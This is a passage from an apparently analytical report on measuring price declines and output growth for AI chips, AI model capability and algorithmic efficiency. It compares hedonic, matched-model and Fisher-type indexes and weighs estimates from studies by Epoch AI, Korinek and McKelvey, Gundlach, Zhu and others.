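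Byrne and colleagues matched 177 Intel desktop processors to scores from SPEC, a non-profit organisation that publishes computer benchmarks. The score they used combined 12 tasks that use whole numbers with 17 that use floating-point numbers. They estimated a separate regression for each pair of neighbouring years and linked the results into one index. This allowed the value of performance to change over time. Their preferred version uses only prices from each chip's first four quarters on sale, because list prices were most likely to be misleading for older chips.

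The table shows the average price change per year in percent.

| Index | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic, SPEC score, early prices | −42 | −46 | −42 |
| Hedonic, SPEC score, all prices | −40 | −42 | −27 |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, early prices | −41 | −18 | −14 |
| Hedonic, technical characteristics, all prices | −41 | −25 | −12 |
| Official PPI | −48 | −26 | −6 |

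While Intel was still cutting prices, all five indexes gave roughly similar results. From 2009 to 2013, the preferred index fell by a total of 89 percent, while the PPI fell by only about 22 percent.

The choice of characteristics mattered even more than the inclusion of old prices. Including older chips' prices slowed the decline in the last period from 42 to 27 percent a year, while replacing the SPEC score with technical characteristics slowed it to 14 percent. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, had been a good guide to performance until heat problems stopped its rise around 2004. Intel then improved performance by adding cores (several processors on one chip) and redesigning them. The regression included the number of cores and six other characteristics, but its estimate of quality still followed clock speed closely and barely rose.

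Kenneth Flamm, an economist who also used technical characteristics, disputed this conclusion and found a real slowdown in price declines. He doubted the hidden-discount explanation because Intel's list prices had kept the same relationship to the prices he collected from a retail website. Byrne and colleagues answered that small buyers may have paid list prices while computer makers negotiated better ones. They also argued that the characteristics-based index makes sense only if chips had barely improved or buyers had stopped caring about performance, and neither seemed plausible.

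The 42 percent figure is less certain than the direction. In the later years, a chip with a 10 percent higher SPEC score cost almost 30 percent more, so the regression gave performance gains a very large weight. That weight may reflect the premium Intel could charge for its fastest chips as much as their usefulness. A cruder calculation, which avoids this problem, is to divide price by performance. Prices fell 11 percent a year and performance rose 29 percent, so the price per unit of performance fell by about 31 percent a year, still five times as fast as the PPI fell in its last four years.

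By February 2018 the Bureau of Labor Statistics had switched to a hedonic model for desktop microprocessors in the Producer Price Index, with a commercial benchmark among its measures of quality. It planned to re-estimate the model every quarter and let a statistical procedure choose the variables. This limits personal judgement but means that the definition of quality can change from quarter to quarter. Intel's pricing practice has persisted; Adams and Sawyer (2024) find in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing* that microprocessor prices still change mostly when a new model replaces an old one.

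### What a matched-model index would show for AI chips

AI chips have the same problem, since the price of a given chip changes little while each new generation is much faster. In Epoch AI's data, the H100 line's performance per dollar rose by only about 8 percent a year after inflation between early 2023 and the end of 2025, a rate at which it would double in about nine years. For all purchases together, it rose by 49 percent a year.

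A matched-model index for all the chips in the data would miss even more of the improvement. Weighted by spending, it shows prices falling by about 3 percent a year before inflation. The decline is this small partly because Epoch AI holds the price of every chip constant except those in the H100 line, and real prices probably moved more. But even if the H100's 8 percent were typical of all chips, the index would leave out most of the improvement.

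The error arises when a new chip enters the index. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 cost about 1.6 times as much as an H100 and had 3.8 times its Total Processing Performance. A statistician who links the two chips at these prices treats one GB300 as equivalent to 1.6 H100s, so the index leaves out the rest of the performance difference. Court warned that linking works only if the old and new products are competitively priced.

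Griliches suggested testing a quality adjustment by checking whether products that look overpriced lose customers. Quarterly spending on the H100 and H200 fell from $23.0 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion, about 1 percent of the total, at the end of 2025. Nvidia's production plans contributed to the fall, but buyers clearly did not consider an H100 at $26,000 as good value as the alternatives. Berndt and Griliches noted in their work on microcomputers that price indexes based on different sets of models agree when the market is in equilibrium but can differ when it isn't.

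The 49 percent figure isn't a hedonic estimate either. It fixes b at 1 and measures quality only by arithmetic speed, which could become as misleading as clock speed did for Intel's processors. The GB300's much larger advantage on the Inference Performance Index suggests that this is already happening for AI agents. A hedonic regression would estimate from prices how much buyers value speed, memory and links between chips. But Epoch AI's price data covers only 24 chips, far fewer than Byrne and colleagues had, and these features usually improve together, so the estimates of their separate values would be very uncertain.

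Forecasters of training compute can largely avoid the problem, because they want to know how many operations a budget buys. For them, a chip that does twice as many operations at the same utilisation counts as twice as much hardware, so b equals 1 by definition. An economist measuring how much AI hardware adds to real investment needs to know the value of those operations to users, which may rise more slowly or more quickly than their number.

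### Official computer prices in 2025 and 2026

Official US figures show almost no recent decline in computer prices. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross domestic purchases* series for computers, with 2017 as 100, was 95.1 in 2024 and 95.3 in 2025. Prices fell by less than 5 percent over those eight years, compared with about 24 percent a year in the late 1990s.

By contrast, Epoch AI calculates that AI chips bought in 2025 delivered on average 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. The two figures are compatible because the official index covers complete computers of all kinds, while Epoch AI counts only the price of the AI chip. But using the official index to convert spending on AI hardware into computing power would miss nearly all of the gain.

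Official computer prices jumped in early 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers* index rose at annual rates between 0.7 and 5.8 percent in the first three quarters of 2025 and fell at a 2.4 percent annual rate in the fourth. It then rose at a 13.9 percent annual rate in the first quarter of 2026, or about 3.3 percent in three months. Steeply rising memory prices probably explain part of the increase.

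The old dispute over quality has returned in software, where prices rose even faster. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) examines a category whose price index fell by about 5 percent a year for decades, then rose at an annual rate of 73 percent between November 2025 and March 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for this category and makes no explicit quality adjustment. That worked tolerably while publishers discounted old versions when they released new ones. With subscriptions, customers get improvements continuously, and there is no old version whose price could fall.

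Part of the rise came from accessories such as flash drives, which the consumer price category includes along with software. Flash drive prices rose by about 70 percent in those months as data centres bought up memory chips. Removing such accessories lowers the annual rate from 73 to 52 percent. Barbarino and colleagues then tried to adjust for AI features in ordinary software. They compared successive versions of three leading model families and found an average gain of 39 percent over 117 benchmark comparisons. If a quarter of that gain reached consumers as better software, the annual rate would fall to 22 percent, and if half did, to about 1 percent. Nobody knows the right share, so the official figure and a rate close to zero are both defensible.

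Statistical offices have generally been reluctant to make adjustments this large. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) notes that quality-adjusted price declines of 20 to 30 percent a year are outliers in official statistics, and estimates that the quality-adjusted price of AI models' output is falling far faster.

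## The falling price of a fixed level of AI capability

Customers pay AI companies for answers, code and finished tasks. The price of these can fall much faster than the price of hardware, because newer models need fewer operations to do the same work. To measure the fall, analysts pick a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), fix a score on it, and look for the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date. For each model, they calculate

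*cost of a score = tokens used × price per token*

Developers charge for the tokens a model reads and writes, including those it writes while working out an answer. Suppose an old model answers a question in 500 tokens at $10 per million, and a new one needs 2,000 tokens at $1 per million. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the price of the answer has fallen only 2.5-fold, from 0.5 to 0.2 cents.

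*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI released an o3 reasoning model that could score 75 percent for about $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold fall in price, or about 80-fold a year.

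### Estimates of the annual fall

The average decline is much slower than in that example. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill has fallen about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, about 8 percent of the price remains after a year (0.53^4), which is about a 13-fold decline. The annual decline was 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

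Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark, then estimated

*ln(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × ln(s / (1 − s)) + c × t*

where s is the model's score and t is time in years. The coefficient c measures how fast the cost falls for a given score. The main version includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer who cares only about those two things would ignore the rest.

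| Benchmark | Annual fall, main version | 90% interval | Annual fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7–32.2 | 1.6-fold |

The software estimate rests on only 13 price records, and its interval includes the possibility that prices did not fall at all.

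Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied prices on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenRouter, a marketplace for many companies' models. They sorted models into tiers by measured intelligence and found that prices fell but still varied widely within each tier. In a later version, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of intelligence fell roughly a thousandfold in total.

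A hedonic index shows a much slower decline. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimated one capability score per model from 64 benchmarks and regressed posted token prices on that score. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price at constant capability fell about 40 percent a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. A matched-model index fell only 7 percent a year, because companies rarely changed the price of an existing model. As with Intel's processors, the improvement came from new models that cost about as much as the old ones.

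The table compares these estimates with an earlier one by Epoch AI, which covered six benchmarks over three years.

| Estimate | What it follows | Annual fall | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Token price of models that reach a score | 9- to 900-fold | 8 months to 2.1 years |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of a score | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark run | 5- to 10-fold | 2.0 to 2.9 years |
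| Zhu | Typical token price at fixed capability | 1.7-fold | 9 years |

### Why the rates differ so much

Much of the range in Epoch AI's earlier estimate comes from the choice of milestone. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, but for other milestones the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern within GPQA Diamond, where the cost of the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year and the cost of the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

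According to Roodman and Bye, the price of a newly reached level of performance initially falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate has slowed to 4.7-fold a year. One possible reason is that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium. Extending the initial rate for two years would give a predicted fall of about 5,600-fold. If the rate instead slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold, the price falls about 350-fold.

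Longer answers explain part of the gap between Epoch AI's 2025 figures and the lower ones from Gundlach and colleagues. Reasoning models often cost less per token but write many more tokens, so measuring only token prices exaggerates the savings. Gundlach and colleagues also used almost ten times as many models per benchmark and left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.

Zhu's rate is lower partly because it reflects all the models on sale. A single very cheap model can cut the minimum price at once while hardly moving the average. But even the lowest token price among highly capable models fell only about 2.3-fold a year in Zhu's analysis. Differences in the period and the measure of capability may explain the rest of the gap, though nobody has reconciled the two sets of results. Zhu also tried to estimate the price per completed task and could not establish that it had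 fallen. That test was weak because Zhu had only one measurement of token counts, from mid-2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month.

All these methods assume that a given score means the same thing at every date. If a new model has seen the test questions during training, it can reach an old score without the ability that the score used to require, and the price of capability will seem to fall faster than it does. Zhu found signs of this problem in six benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. Removing them barely changed the ranking of models (correlation 0.998), but under one standard correction for measurement error, it reduced the estimated annual price decline from 53 to 30 percent. A price index depends on how far apart models are in capability, which a ranking doesn't show.

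Meanwhile, the price of the best available performance has risen. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running the top-scoring model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year, because the best models are larger and reason for longer. On GPQA Diamond, roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. A forecaster can therefore use the price of a fixed score to estimate when an existing ability will become cheap, but not what the next ability will cost.

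### Korinek and McKelvey's index of AI output

*Measuring the AI Economy* applies a price at fixed capability to the whole US AI industry. Korinek and McKelvey first estimate how much computing US data centres did, mainly from their electricity use, and value it at rental prices. By this estimate, spending on AI compute rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Because they lack data on the split, they assume that half the compute went to inference and half to training and research.

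For inference, they build a deflator from the lowest token price in each of Demirer and colleagues' intelligence tiers, combining the monthly changes into a chained Fisher index. This index falls about 97 percent a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens of the same quality. But answers to benchmark questions also grow about 2.2 times as long each year, so Korinek and McKelvey divide:

*35 / 2.2 ≈ 16*

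A dollar therefore buys about 16 times as much inference as a year earlier. Multiplying by the growth in spending gives the growth in inference output:

*2.45 × 16 ≈ 39*

They treat training differently. They multiply the growth in physical compute by an estimate of how much more efficient training methods became, which is roughly threefold a year. Their results imply a factor of 2.83:

*3.12 × 2.83 ≈ 8.8*

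The next table gives the results as growth factors. Korinek and McKelvey report the 2024 total as 2,290 percent growth, which is a 23.9-fold increase.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on compute | 2.45 | 2.42 |
| Physical compute | 3.12 | 3.14 |
| Quality-adjusted inference | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| Quality-adjusted training | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| Quality-adjusted AI output | 23.9 | 23.7 |

Spending grew by about 144 percent a year and physical compute by about 213 percent. In their policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey name better algorithms as the largest source of growth, ahead of larger data centres and more efficient chips.

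Korinek and McKelvey measure training and inference by different methods, which has a large effect on their total. If inference output grew 39-fold while physical compute grew 3.12-fold, each unit of inference compute must have produced 12.5 times as much as a year before. For training, the corresponding gain is only 2.83-fold. Inference may have improved faster, since developers can spend extra training compute on a small model that is cheap to run. But Gundlach and colleagues attribute only about a threefold annual gain to better algorithms, based on prices of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. If Korinek and McKelvey had measured inference the way they measure training, their total would have grown about ninefold instead of 24-fold.

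### How the index formula changes the total

Korinek and McKelvey combine the growth of inference and training into one figure. Because they split compute equally, each half accounts for the same spending in every year. The arithmetic average of the two growth factors is

*(39.0 + 8.8) / 2 = 23.9*

With equal spending shares, this is the Laspeyres index, and it matches their published total. The Paasche index is the harmonic average:

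*2 / (1/39.0 + 1/8.8) ≈ 14.4*

The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the Paasche and Laspeyres indexes, about 18.5. Output therefore grew in 2024 by roughly 1,340 percent by the Paasche formula, 1,750 percent by Fisher and 2,290 percent by Laspeyres. After two years the gap is wider, with increases of 208-fold, 343-fold and 567-fold, respectively. Korinek and McKelvey use a chained Fisher index for their inference prices and for another measure, AI GDP, so 18.5 would be more consistent with those measures as the figure for total output.

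The following table repeats the 2024 calculation with other estimates of how fast inference prices fall. It keeps training growth at 8.8-fold and does not adjust for the different periods the estimates cover.

| Annual fall in inference price | Inference growth | Laspeyres | Fisher | Paasche |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold (Korinek and McKelvey) | 39.0 | 23.9 | 18.5 | 14.4 |
| 13-fold (Roodman) | 31.9 | 20.3 | 16.8 | 13.8 |
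| 5-fold (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | 12.3 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 10.3 |
| 1.7-fold (Zhu) | 4.1 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

The choice of formula matters only when inference and training grow at very different rates. With the 5-fold estimate, all three formulas give about the same answer. Korinek and McKelvey argue that growth would still be extraordinary if their quality adjustment were somewhat too large, and the table supports them, since even Zhu's rate gives a 6-fold increase in a year. But a range from 6-fold to 24-fold is too wide for a forecaster to treat the headline figure as a measurement.

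### Benchmark scores and economic value

A model that performs far better on tests may be only slightly more useful. The economics blog Conversable Economist objects that hedonic adjustments measure what producers make without directly accounting for how much buyers value it. Extra speed and power may add little value beyond some point, so a 2,000 percent rise in adjusted output need not mean an equal rise in value.

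Buyers' behaviour supports part of this objection. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Open models' share of tokens still stayed below 30 percent. *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, a commentary on the study, interprets this as a sign that customers care about far more than intelligence. An index that follows the cheapest model in each tier may therefore track prices that most customers don't pay.

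Bay Area Science's *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, which summarizes the same research, adds that average prices weighted by use stayed fairly flat while the price per unit of intelligence fell. Buyers seem to have moved to better models at similar prices instead of keeping the old quality and saving money, which suggests they valued at least some of the improvement.

In 2026 many customers began to choose cheaper models. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business payments company Ramp, told Fortune (2026) that falling AI prices partly reflected customers switching to simpler models. He told Phillips that the companies using AI the most were slowing their spending the most, because a fairly cheap model can do a lot of work. For many tasks, then, the last few points on a benchmark may add little value for customers.

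Estimates of how demand responds to price also conflict. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter traffic, finds that a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity just above one, so a 10 percent price cut would raise use by slightly more than 10 percent. The first estimate compares different models, and expensive models tend to be better, which can hide the effect of price. The second better measures that effect, though Demirer and colleagues call it preliminary. It implies that a price cut by itself leaves customers' total spending roughly unchanged. If so, most of the growth in AI spending came from new users and new uses.

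New abilities create an error in the other direction. If no model could do a task last year, there is no earlier price to compare with this year's. Korinek and McKelvey add a new intelligence tier to their index only in the month after it first appears, so the index captures later price cuts but not the benefit of gaining the ability. They cite the economist Jerry Hausman's estimate that the official US consumer price index overstated telecommunications inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because statisticians left out mobile phones.

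Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and economic value is uncertain, and that customers often use an overly powerful model for a simple task, which reduces the benefit of better models. But they point out that people probably get more from AI than they pay for it, and that many pay nothing. Free use still counts in their estimates, because they measure output from computing instead of sales.

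### Margins and subsidised prices

Part of the fall in AI prices may come from companies accepting lower profits. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr noted that investors cover large losses at AI companies, so low prices partly reflect subsidies. A constant subsidy makes AI look cheap without changing the annual rate at which prices fall, but a growing one makes technical progress look faster than it is.

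Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with open-weight models. Many companies can run the same open model, so competition should keep markups small. On GPQA Diamond, costs fell 5.3-fold a year for all models and 4.6-fold for open ones, so shrinking margins could explain only a small part of the decline. In mathematics, the rates were 11.7-fold and 4.7-fold, so shrinking margins could explain much more of it. All four estimates have wide intervals.

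Korinek and McKelvey estimate spending from the cost of computing but deflate it with the prices customers pay, which works only if the ratio of price to cost stays constant. They defend this assumption with evidence that AI companies earn positive but modest gross margins on inference, and they set revenue at 1.5 times compute cost. If that markup had disappeared during 2024, inference output would have grown 26-fold instead of 39-fold. The loss of the markup could therefore account for a third of the measured increase, or more if companies sold below cost.

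They also assume that the rental price of each type of chip never changes. One-year contracts for H100s became about 15 percent cheaper between late 2024 and October 2025. If all rental prices had fallen that much, spending in 2025 would have grown about 2.1-fold instead of 2.42-fold, and inference output 33-fold instead of 38.5-fold.

Both assumptions became harder to defend in 2026. Chip rents rose, and Phillips attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent, a drop that would take about seven and a half months at Roodman's average rate. An analyst who applied Korinek and McKelvey's method to 2026 without new data on margins would count such cuts as additional output.

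### The upper bound for US growth

Korinek and McKelvey calculate "AI GDP" by treating the AI industry as a separate country. They add up training and AI services, then subtract what the industry buys from the rest of the economy, such as electricity and labour. In 2025 this came to about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. After quality adjustment, AI GDP grew about 2,600 percent in 2024 and 2,658 percent in 2025, which would make the 2025 figure $31 trillion in 2023 dollars. That is more than total US output in 2023, so it cannot measure what buyers would have paid.

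Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality gains would have added at most 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. These are upper bounds because they assume every improvement in AI passes directly into final goods and services. Most AI output is an input to other work, and a company doesn't automatically produce twice as much when its AI model scores twice as high.

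The Fisher formula alone can roughly reproduce the figure for 2024. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI services revenue was about 0.1 percent of US GDP in 2023 and 0.23 percent in 2024. A 39-fold increase in those services adds about 3.8 percentage points to growth at 2023 prices, but only about 0.2 points at 2024 prices. The Fisher formula takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors, which gives about 2 points. Nearly all of the upper bound therefore comes from valuing 2024 AI output at the much higher prices of 2023, when customers bought far less.

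Korinek and McKelvey think the error in measuring AI is still too small to change GDP figures materially. They also accept earlier findings that errors in measuring computers and the internet were too small to explain the productivity slowdown. Their concern is about the future. Better computers helped people work, so the number of workers and their hours limited the gains. AI may increasingly do the work itself. Buyers would then compare its price with human wages instead of with the price of last year's model, and the price might fall more slowly even as AI output kept growing.

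## Training compute adjusted for better algorithms and for inference

Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and it doesn't include prices. Developers know their own training compute, so nearly all the uncertainty is in algorithmic efficiency. Measuring that exactly would require training a model with outdated methods and enough compute to match the newest model, which nobody pays to do. Analysts instead fit a curve that relates performance to training compute and release date, then use it to calculate how much less compute would reach the same score a year later.

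### Estimates from language-model loss

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this method to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. Their measure of performance was loss on standard collections of text, and they started from a known scaling law:

*L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β*

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the loss that no model can avoid. The other letters are constants. A larger model shrinks the second term, and more training tokens shrink the third. The researchers assumed that each year of better methods has the same effect as increasing N and D by fixed percentages. Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, effective compute grows by the product of the two growth factors. For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double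 every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, or 2.7-fold a year, the source of the often quoted figure of about threefold. The 95 percent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a 22,000-fold gain, but no comparison in the data showed even a 10,000-fold gain.

Models grew larger as methods improved, so the two effects are hard to separate. The study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by one of the study's authors, calls this assumption clearly false and accepts that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The study's method also can't distinguish better algorithms from better training text, so its "algorithmic" efficiency includes both.

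### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is built

Loss on a collection of text says little about what a model can do after reinforcement learning. Benchmarks are closer to practical ability, but most last only a year or two before the best models score near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both rest on a formula from educational testing:

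*expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))*

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores together. Two models tested on different benchmarks still get comparable values if other models were tested on both, because those models' scores show which benchmark is harder.

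The slope matters because benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate models. Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. A forecaster who followed only ARC-AGI would see more than twice as much progress as one who followed only WeirdML.

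The index's zero point and units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of the model's benchmark scores are between 10 and 90 percent, because scores near either end are weak evidence of capability. The index now covers 41 benchmarks. The calculation doesn't use release dates or compute, so analysts can compare the index with both without circular reasoning.

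A single capability score hides specialisation. Claude models do better on coding benchmarks than their score predicts and worse on one that tests image understanding, while Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. The score also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

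### From capability to efficiency

To turn capability into algorithmic efficiency, Ho, Denain and colleagues used

*C = k × ln(F) + b*

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is the effect of compute on capability and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share their methods and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168, on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

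*e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6*

The result is very sensitive to k, as the estimates for the separate families show.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Annual rise in b | Annual efficiency gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 7–50 |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute adds little to capability, better methods must explain more of the observed progress, and each step in capability also corresponds to a larger increase in compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to exclude it.

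Leading models gained 0.55 capability units a year in total, so by the central estimate better methods contributed a little over half. The 2024 study attributed 5 to 40 percent of the gains in its data to algorithms and the rest to compute. Part of the difference may come from reasoning models, which appeared after that study's data ended.

### Catching up with an existing model

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives a much higher estimate, based on how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. For each score on a widely used index of benchmarks, it finds the least training compute any model had used to reach that score by each date, then fits a line through those models to estimate the annual reduction. For 2023 to 2025, the median reduction across scores was 16-fold a year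 and a weighted average was 57-fold.

The individual lines rest on very few models. One score gave a saving of about 2-fold a year, based on two models released five weeks apart, and another gave 30,000-fold. A critic objected that the average was high because of two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the analyst removed them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic then withdrew that claim but still considered the method unreliable because its results vary so much.

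Even a reliable catch-up rate would overstate the progress available to a leading developer. Followers can distil a stronger model without counting the compute used to train it as part of their own training compute. Later models may also have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and many reason for longer before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to inference.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Annual gain | Range |
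|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss on standard texts | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability of leading models | 6-fold | 1–50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability of the most efficient models | 9-fold | 3–40 |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach an existing score | 16- to 57-fold | 2–30,000 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | Judgement, including all stages of training | 10-fold | 2–50 |

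*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that agree much more closely, with halving times of six to eight months: the 2024 loss study's, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and the threefold gain in *The Price of Progress*. But the last figure comes from the cost of running models, and training efficiency could improve at a different rate.

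The differences compound quickly. A level of capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training today would take about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in three years if efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, 5 × 10^23 at 6-fold and 5 × 10^20 at 60-fold. At the highest rate, a single H100 running at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak could complete the training in about two weeks, which is a good reason to doubt that this rate can hold for long.

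### Savings that grow with scale

If efficiency rose tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be almost a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which was released nearly six years earlier, even though their designs are broadly similar. Epoch AI suggests that much of the gain came from better training data. Some may also come from methods that save more compute in larger training runs.

The compute saved by a new method depends on scale when the method changes how fast loss falls with compute. Suppose the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^(−p) with the old method and as C^(−q) with the new one. To match the new method at C operations, the old method needs a number of operations proportional to C^(q/p). The new method therefore reduces the compute needed by a factor proportional to C^(q/p − 1). This factor is the same at every scale if p and q are equal, and grows with C if q is larger.

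*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used small models to compare Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, with LSTMs, the design they replaced. At a loss that small models reach easily, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM. At a lower loss the factor was 29, and at the scale of training runs in 2017 it was about 77. For 2023, the researchers extrapolated a factor of 352, even for an early version of the Transformer.

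Most of the other improvements tested each reduced compute by less than a factor of two, and by about the same factor at every scale. Their savings also overlapped, so all the improvements together achieved only a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

The second important change was a better balance between model size and training text. Developers had followed advice from 2020 to put most extra compute into larger models, until the 2022 Chinchilla study showed that they should increase parameters and text in equal proportion. By 2023, this change had reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.7. Together, this change and the Transformer account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain on a logarithmic scale. The total reconstructed gain is 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1-fold a year, compared with 22,000-fold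 in the 2024 study.

These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, but the 2023 estimate applies to training runs of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, thousands of times larger than any run in the study. A small error in either exponent would change the result considerably. The experiments also left out changes in training data and in reinforcement learning.

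Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a simple illustration with made-up numbers. He supposes that mixture of experts, a design in which a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, saves a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. If the saving follows a power law between those points, it is

*1.1 × (C / 10^20)^0.112*

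or about 1.8 at 10^22 and 3.1 at 10^24. With training runs growing fourfold a year, this one method would appear to improve by 17 percent annually, although nobody had changed it.

A cap on training runs would limit developers for longer if most algorithmic savings depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) compares two figures from an earlier version of the Transformer study. For developers whose training runs grew with the industry's, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Forethought concludes that a cap would weaken more slowly than the usual threefold figure implies.

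However, Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year before its article without much growth in training compute. Better data is a more plausible explanation for such gains than scale.

### The base-period problem again

Measured progress in algorithms depends on the scale of training at which methods are compared, just as measured growth in computer output depends on whether statisticians use old or new prices. In Davidson's second illustration, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and, using better methods, another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The company can compare the two sets of methods at either scale.

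| Scale of comparison | FLOP with 2026 methods | FLOP needed with 2025 methods | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 3.3-fold |
| 2025 | 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.5-fold |

The geometric mean of the two gains, which corresponds to the Fisher index, is 2.9-fold. The 3.3-fold gain helps explain how much better the 2026 model is than its predecessor. The 2.5-fold gain is a better guide to what the new methods would achieve if a chip shortage or a legal limit kept training runs at their old size.

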